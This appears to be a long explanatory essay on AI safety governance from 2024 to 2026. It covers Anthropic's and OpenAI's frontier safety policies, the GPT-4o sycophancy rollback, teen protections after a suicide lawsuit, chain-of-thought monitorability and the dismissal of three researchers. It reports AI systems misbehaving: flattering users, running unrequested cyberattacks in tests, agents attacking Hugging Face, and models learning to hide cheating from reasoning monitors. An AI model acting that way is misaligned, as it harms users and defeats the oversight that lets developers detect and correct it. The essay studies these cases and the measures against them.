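The ASL-3 safeguards were nevertheless a change in practice. Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it limited how fast data could leave its network. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten gigabytes an hour, a thief would need more than eight days to copy them out, which would give the security team time to notice.

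Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very like the policy. In his account, a classifier affects the engineers who run the model, the staff who answer customers' complaints, and the partners who sell access to it. Many of these people had other priorities, and some had different views about what was dangerous. He says the policy gave them a shared goal and an official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to coordinate the work. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked this kind of authority.

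Karnofsky helped invent the policy and now works on it at Anthropic, so he has reasons to think well of it. But his account is more credible because he also admits that he isn't sure the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and that the focus on stolen weights may have drawn attention from more ordinary security.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company abandoned that commitment in February 2026. The 2026 version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights against hackers who work for a state is now mostly a recommendation for the industry.

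Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but its own safeguards are weaker. The company also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

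Its main argument was that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the cautious developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

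Anthropic had also hoped the tests would show a clear line that would persuade governments to act once a model crossed it, but it found a wide grey area instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

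Another reason, Karnofsky said, was that staff were under enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to pause. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself. A commitment that is too hard to keep can thus make the tests meant to trigger it less reliable.

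The rewrite came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the two in its headline. The dispute probably had less influence than the headline suggested, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Engadget quotes Painter, by then a director of METR, who said the new policy showed that Anthropic thought it needed to shift into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

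Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. TheZvi collected their replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Someone had earlier complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause or for how long, and Hubinger had rebuked them, insisting that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka said employees benefited from such assurances because they made it more acceptable to work there. He thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted Anthropic to be accountable for having made the promise.

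Anthropic's defenders could point out that the first version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. TheZvi replied that following a reckless competitor over a threshold is different from being willing to cross it first.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards. The classifiers and network limits therefore outlasted the pledge that had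 led Anthropic to build them. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

### Astra and the Critical level

In the same post, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a test of that prediction six months later.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber attacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

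On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new, stricter security requirements. As Anthropic did over biological weapons risk, OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that the model was safe. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

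This is close to the sequence METR proposed in 2023, but only 27 days passed between the warning and the first release. Karnofsky's prediction largely held, since OpenAI changed how it worked on Astra and who could use it but did not abandon the model.

OpenAI may also have had reasons for caution other than the policy. On 20 July the company had discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and that alone could have led it to tighten security. The precautions for GPT-5.3-Codex are better evidence that the framework matters, because OpenAI took them five months before the attack. SB 53, in force since January, also gave the company a legal reason to follow its published policy.

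Much now depends on safeguards such as OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with these classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests don't measure how often the released version would misbehave, but they show the kind of behavior the safeguards have to prevent.

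Anthropic's February policy would have treated such a model differently. Williams and Freund point out that it no longer mentioned cyber operations, which earlier versions had kept under assessment. A model could have matched Astra's skill at hacking without crossing any threshold Anthropic had named. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic did pause some training that summer, but in response to hacks by rogue agents.

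## GPT-4o in 2025: users' complaints and an update withdrawn in days

In April 2025, complaints from ChatGPT's users led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, within a few days. Users objected to the model's sycophancy, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. By comparison, frontier safety policies took two years to get from a research group's proposal to a state law.

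### Five days in April

OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added the staff's account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They wrote for the *New York Times*, which has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023, but their account agrees with OpenAI's on most points.

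Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to small groups of users, who preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. Three employees told the *Times* that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some found the model's behaviour slightly off. Perhaps the Slack discussion never reached the formal review.

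Experienced testers had expressed doubt about HH, but its other test results were good. Managers had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. They released HH. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call", an admission that is believable because it embarrasses the company.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing HH |
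| Friday 25 April | The release finished, and Altman announced a better personality |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decided to withdraw HH and changed the model's hidden instructions overnight |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the version from late March, which took about a day |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and OpenAI published its short account |
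| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its long account |

Users had posted examples all weekend. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

The programmer Willison (2025) compared the model's hidden instructions from before and after Sunday night. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". That week, an OpenAI employee blamed the old wording, but the company later said it wasn't the cause.

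Press coverage doesn't explain the withdrawal well. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) and Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) both appeared after OpenAI had started to restore the old version. Coverage may have affected how much the company then disclosed. On 30 April, Willison called OpenAI's short account "relatively thin" and said several journalists had contacted him about the story. OpenAI published its long account two days later, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

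### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

In feedback training, the reward for an answer can combine several scores. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose a pupil shows the school chatbot a weak essay and asks if it is ready to hand in. The chatbot could say honestly that the essay doesn't address the question, or flatter the pupil by calling it brilliant. A reward model trained to recognise good advice scores the honest answer 9 out of 10 and the flattering one 6, but pupils rate the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9.

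| Answer | Advice score | Pupils' rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9 | 6 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.8 |

The flattering answer scores higher once ratings count for more than half, even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot. The pupil also rates the answer before her teacher has marked the essay, so her rating reflects how the answer felt rather than whether it helped. OpenAI made the same point when it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

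Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, suggests that sycophancy is likely when the person who writes a request also rates the answer. A contractor who compares two comments on a stranger's essay has less reason to favor the more flattering one.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. In an early assessment, the company said that changes that had looked good separately may have caused the problem in combination. Staff gave the *Times* a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the ratings, and neither account includes such an experiment.

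According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests before April 2025 and sped up that work because of the complaints.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In the long account, OpenAI announced these changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
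- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could block a launch, even if trial users liked the model.
- Testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Volunteers would sometimes try a new version before its release.
- It would improve both its automatic tests and its trials with users.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

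OpenAI carried out the first of these within months. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

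That is a large change in training as well as testing. But if OpenAI used the same grader for both, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader, which resembles the original fault. Small details of a test can also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, a public test of how often models give in when a user disputes their answer, and found that moving an instruction about the answer's format changed that rate. OpenAI used a different test, and a threefold difference is harder to dismiss, but outsiders can't check it.

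Later system cards give sycophancy less explicit attention. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance but include no separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section titled "Sycophancy", but one section forecasts misbehaviour, which could include flattery, in ChatGPT conversations.

The forecasts use a method that might have caught HH. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and grades the new reply for forbidden content. In April 2025 OpenAI mostly knew whether trial users liked the answers, but this method lets it look for particular faults in the answers before release.

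It is harder to tell whether the promise about blocking launches changed anything. System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so they are unlikely to mention a model it held back because of its personality.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said the new model was cold and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

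The protest also influenced later models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that these users had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Commercial pressure also favored a warmer model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

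OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, except for some business and education customers, who kept it until April. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that the company justified this by saying only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that percentage counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates GPT-4o's popularity, because free users couldn't choose it. And 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people.

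The protesters may have wanted warmth without flattery, since a warm answer can still tell the pupil that her essay misses the question. But GPT-4o was less safe than GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI responded to its users quickly both times, but this made ChatGPT safer only in April. Although users can tell a company what they dislike about an answer, someone else has to judge whether it is good for them.

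As a partial compromise, engineers let users choose a friendlier personality but had ChatGPT pass some sensitive conversations to a safer model, whichever model the user had picked.

### A lawsuit and new protections for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for weeks. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

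The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A week later it published a 120-day plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the plan included stronger protection for teenagers and sending some conversations with distressed users to a reasoning model.

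OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. A parent can link an account to a child's, limit the hours of use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm. OpenAI also built age prediction, which estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. By the end of January 2026 it was running in most markets. *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, published in August 2026, was the first OpenAI publication to include dedicated tests of how a model treats teenagers.

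Some of this work began before the lawsuit. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues in June about his team's efforts to protect vulnerable users, and the GPT-5 system card mentioned work with clinicians 19 days before the Raines sued. The suit probably sped up parental controls, which OpenAI announced on the day the suit became public.

*Times* reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI had not been looking for such cases. The paper also published the Raines' story on the day they sued, so the effects of the article and the lawsuit are almost impossible to separate.

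OpenAI acted before the courts had ruled on the Raine case. The suit brought a detailed record of the conversations and the prospect of paying damages. That prospect was more serious because in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida had let most of a suit proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chats and agreed to a settlement. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

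Regulators acted later still. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions to children. In October California passed a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both came too late to have prompted the plan of 2 September, but the law makes similar protections harder to drop. Politics may also have affected when OpenAI announced age prediction, since it did so on the day Adam's father testified to the Senate.

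Age prediction may last because it also has a commercial use. OpenAI describes it as support for a version of ChatGPT that gives adults more freedom.

### What the figures on suicide measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress.

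OpenAI had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians and released it on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the version from 15 August. The table shows the percentage of answers that didn't break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
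| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 |

The two largest gains come from new tests that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, so a new model could score higher just by making different mistakes. OpenAI had also made the August version warmer after users complained about GPT-5, so some of the improvement may come from reversing that change.

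Clinicians' ratings showed a more modest improvement, with 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians worked with OpenAI and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that answers on these topics that didn't fully meet its standards fell by 65% in real conversations. These figures all describe ChatGPT's answers and don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

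OpenAI made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies part of its standard tests and, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, added simulated long conversations before GPT-5.3 Instant. But on the standard self-harm test for Instant models, the score rose from 83.6% for GPT-5.1 to 93.6% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 87.8% for GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

### Why HH lasted only days

Anyone could see HH's fault and share a screenshot of it, and others could then try the model themselves. Researchers' tests can be nearly as simple. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes one in which a model answers a question correctly, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the researchers check whether the model changes its answer.

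The complaints also began right after a release, so engineers knew which change to examine. OpenAI still had the previous version on its servers. Switching back took about a day and caused the company little more than embarrassment.

By contrast, the harm to vulnerable users developed in private, over weeks or months and through several updates. OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for distress. Rolling back further would also have meant giving up more. The version OpenAI restored in April was sycophantic too, and was the default when Adam Raine died, but the company kept it because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. It did not release GPT-5 until more than three months after the April rollback.

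OpenAI staff had seen this danger years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI stopped working with Replika, a companion app built on its technology, and in 2021 banned developers from using its models for adult content. It did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October 2025, after the protests and the lawsuit.

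## Readable reasoning: a norm agreed between researchers at rival companies

ChatGPT's users could catch GPT-4o flattering them because the flattery was in the answers they read. Other faults are easier to see in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Since 2025, safety researchers at rival companies have tried to agree to keep this text readable. Customers helped to spread RLHF, but researchers can't count on them to spread this norm, because readable reasoning does little to make a chatbot more pleasant to use.

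### Why the reasoning is useful, and how training can spoil it

A language model does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each fragment of text. To solve a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model can do at most 100 consecutive steps before it writes something, and a problem takes 1,000, it will have to write at least nine notes before it finishes. Because it learned from human writing, it usually writes them in ordinary language.

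*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models exploited a flaw in a task or manipulated data, their written reasoning often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second AI system can read this reasoning and block an answer or alert staff. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well the reasoning lets an overseer see what a model is about to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

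The notes are informative partly because developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so making the reasoning look respectable brings no extra reward. Suppose the school chatbot has to check the quotations in a pupil's essay. A real check earns an average reward of 6, because the chatbot misses some errors. Claiming without checking that every quotation is correct earns 10, because the grader scores confident reports highly and can't detect the missing check. Training will push the chatbot towards the false claim, but its reasoning may well show that it checked nothing, and an engineer who reads this can fix the reward.

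Now suppose the developer lets the grader read the reasoning and take off 5 points for such an admission. A false claim with an admission earns 5, which is less than the real check, but a false claim without one still earns 10. The chatbot may keep cheating but stop admitting it, and the engineer would no longer see the cheating in its reasoning.

In March 2025, BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals* described an OpenAI experiment with a similar result. A weaker model read the reasoning of stronger ones to catch them cheating. When the researchers used this monitoring to discourage thoughts of cheating, the stronger models learned to hide their intention.

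Even untouched reasoning is an incomplete record. A model may not need notes for easy tasks, even if it tends to write them, and some harmful acts may also be simple enough to carry out without notes. Korbak and colleagues therefore wanted monitoring to supplement other safety research, not replace it. Panellists who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were more sceptical, objecting that "detection is not prevention".

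### What 41 researchers asked for

The July 2025 paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. None came from xAI or a Chinese developer. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the paper, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and John Schulman of Thinking Machines.

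Several of the authors had spread earlier norms. Geoffrey Irving had brought work on human feedback from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger had defended Anthropic's scaling policy. The group looks much like what Haas called an epistemic community. But its members signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers.

They asked developers to do three things:

- develop tests of monitorability, and agree on standard ones
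- publish the results in system cards, with the method and its limitations
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model

For example, a developer whose model became less readable during training might go back to an earlier version. One that chose a design with unreadable reasoning might explain the choice in the system card. The authors did not ask for a ban on such designs, or on training the reasoning directly. They thought some such training might make models safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. The requests were modest enough for employees of rival companies to endorse easily, but they left companies a lot of freedom.

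The authors made no recommendation on whether companies should show users the reasoning. Users who saw it might report problems, but a company might also start training the reasoning to "look safe" to protect its reputation. If a newspaper printed an ugly sentence from a model's reasoning, the easiest response would be to train such sentences away. Public criticism of this kind could make a model look better while making it harder to oversee.

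### Shared tests and admitted lapses

OpenAI was studying how to monitor reasoning before the paper came out. Some of the paper's authors also worked on the company's later tests, so it's hard to separate the paper's influence from theirs.

Safety research soon relied on readable reasoning. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported a training method that reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledged that these results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. A month later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered a simple test of whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. Any developer can run the test by giving a published prompt to a capable language model.

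In March 2026 OpenAI added a related test to its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It measures how often a model can follow instructions about the wording of its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics question. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning is less likely to be able to disguise it. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI and researchers at three universities released the test's more than 14,000 tasks for others to use. They also tested rivals' models, whose scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

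Fewer companies have stated a rule about training. Of four leading American developers, only OpenAI said in early autumn 2025 that it didn't train against the chain of thought; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't say whether they did. Anthropic then explained its practice in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, but left the subject out of the card for Opus 4.5. By September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was not to show automated graders the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

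Of the four companies, one had a standing rule, one had described its practice for some models, and two had said nothing about theirs. Only the first two have since reported lapses. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google DeepMind and xAI may have had no such accidents, but a company that has never stated a rule has less reason to look for breaches and report them.

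OpenAI sent Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them, and added information that Redwood needed to judge its claims. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood, mostly agreed that the accidental grading had probably done little damage. OpenAI's measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant, and the graders' scores barely depended on whether they saw the reasoning. Redwood said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

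The remaining concern was about rare effects. The affected grader had judged 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood considered a case in which the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those attempts and lost reward for it. The model could then have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its overall score. Redwood put such attempts at 150 in a million, but the two percentages multiply to only 15 in a million. Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough to matter, because OpenAI keeps the total amount of training a commercial secret.

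### A model that writes less down

On 1 September 2026 the technology site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the change as letting the model think longer before writing each fragment of reasoning. In the earlier example, a model that could do 500 steps at a time instead of 100 would need one note instead of nine.

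OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the 2025 paper, called the report "confused" but warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor. In its own safety assessment, OpenAI said Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*. The Turkish site adds that this means only that Astra writes less reasoning on some tasks, not that it can easily fool a monitor.

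By disclosing this, OpenAI did much of what the 2025 paper recommended to developers, and it still released the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who also co-wrote the paper, said that if the report was true it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The commentator Gary Marcus also used the paper, in *Red Alert* (2026), to accuse OpenAI of being about to cross a safety "redline", but his post appeared only the day before the company began releasing Astra. In this case, the public debate took an argument from researchers, who had made it to one another more than a year earlier.

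The problem probably goes beyond one model. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can solve more without writing anything down, as can models with some newer designs. It also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's March study had found that one form of such training reduced this control more than tenfold, so the effect seems to depend on the details. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. One of the researchers was Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before.

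### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who were among the norm's main advocates. All three had written the 2025 paper before OpenAI hired them, with Korbak and Balesni as joint first authors. At the time, Korbak and Wang worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni worked at Apollo.

The *Wall Street Journal* described what happened next in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk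 to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact.

After The Information's report, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. Some of their chats with him on the messaging app Signal had been set to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

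On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its frontier models monitorable, honour its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and support open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

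| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak believes it was his warnings about monitorability | They broke rules on sensitive information; raising concerns played no part |
| Leak of Astra's design | All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company | It suspected them of a leak but has published no evidence |
| Use of Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
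| Wang's access to an executive's email | She says she opened a message by mistake and reported it immediately | It had no problem with the access itself |

The three say they heard different reasons for their firing. Korbak was told it was for how he had communicated with METR, Balesni for speaking too much to outside safety groups, and Wang for the email. Korbak wrote that he got nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express (2026). Later in October, OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

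Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong reasons not to admit it, so its denial can't reassure staff much. But TheZvi concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company with a good case might also keep quiet for legal reasons. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

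### Whether going public helped

Informal contact had served the norm well for a year. Researchers from several companies could write a paper together, and OpenAI could show Redwood an embarrassing draft. But this depended on a few people whom both sides trusted, and nobody had settled what they were allowed to tell each other. The news story about Astra probably made matters worse by turning a conversation about safety into a suspected leak. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs would have reason to be careful whichever side is right.

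OpenAI answered the letter publicly, agreeing that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This was more than Balesni's private proposal had visibly achieved, but OpenAI did not rule out any design, and its statement contained no rules for contact with outsiders. The company also gave up little by agreeing, because it had been publishing research on monitorability since long before the letter.

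On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised such access on 12 September, and talks with assessors were under way when the researchers left, so the letter can't have started this process. It may have made the promise harder to drop. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to check whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to work against its developers.

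TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Assessors can't use OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. All three dismissed researchers regard this as a retreat from Altman's promise.

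Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This is close to what the 2025 paper requested, but when OpenAI explained its stronger safeguards, it linked them to the Hugging Face attack and did not mention the letter.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than any one dismissal. A company can promise to keep graders away from the reasoning without revealing much to its rivals about how its models work, but a promise to avoid certain designs is harder to verify because its model designs are among its most valuable secrets. In October Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its employees not to share information about model architectures with METR.

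## The slowdown debate of 2026: escaped agents, a resignation and training pauses

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers during a wider argument about whether AI companies should slow down. In July, OpenAI's own agents had attacked another business. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned in front of a worldwide audience, and by the end of that month OpenAI had paused part of its training twice. The first pauses came before the public outcry, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the outcry made the companies stop.

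| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part in the attack | Statement |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Change in practice |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | Change in practice |
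| 31 August | Anthropic discloses a pause in some training | Change in practice |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Statement |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and he and Altman promise to let in outside evaluators | Statement |
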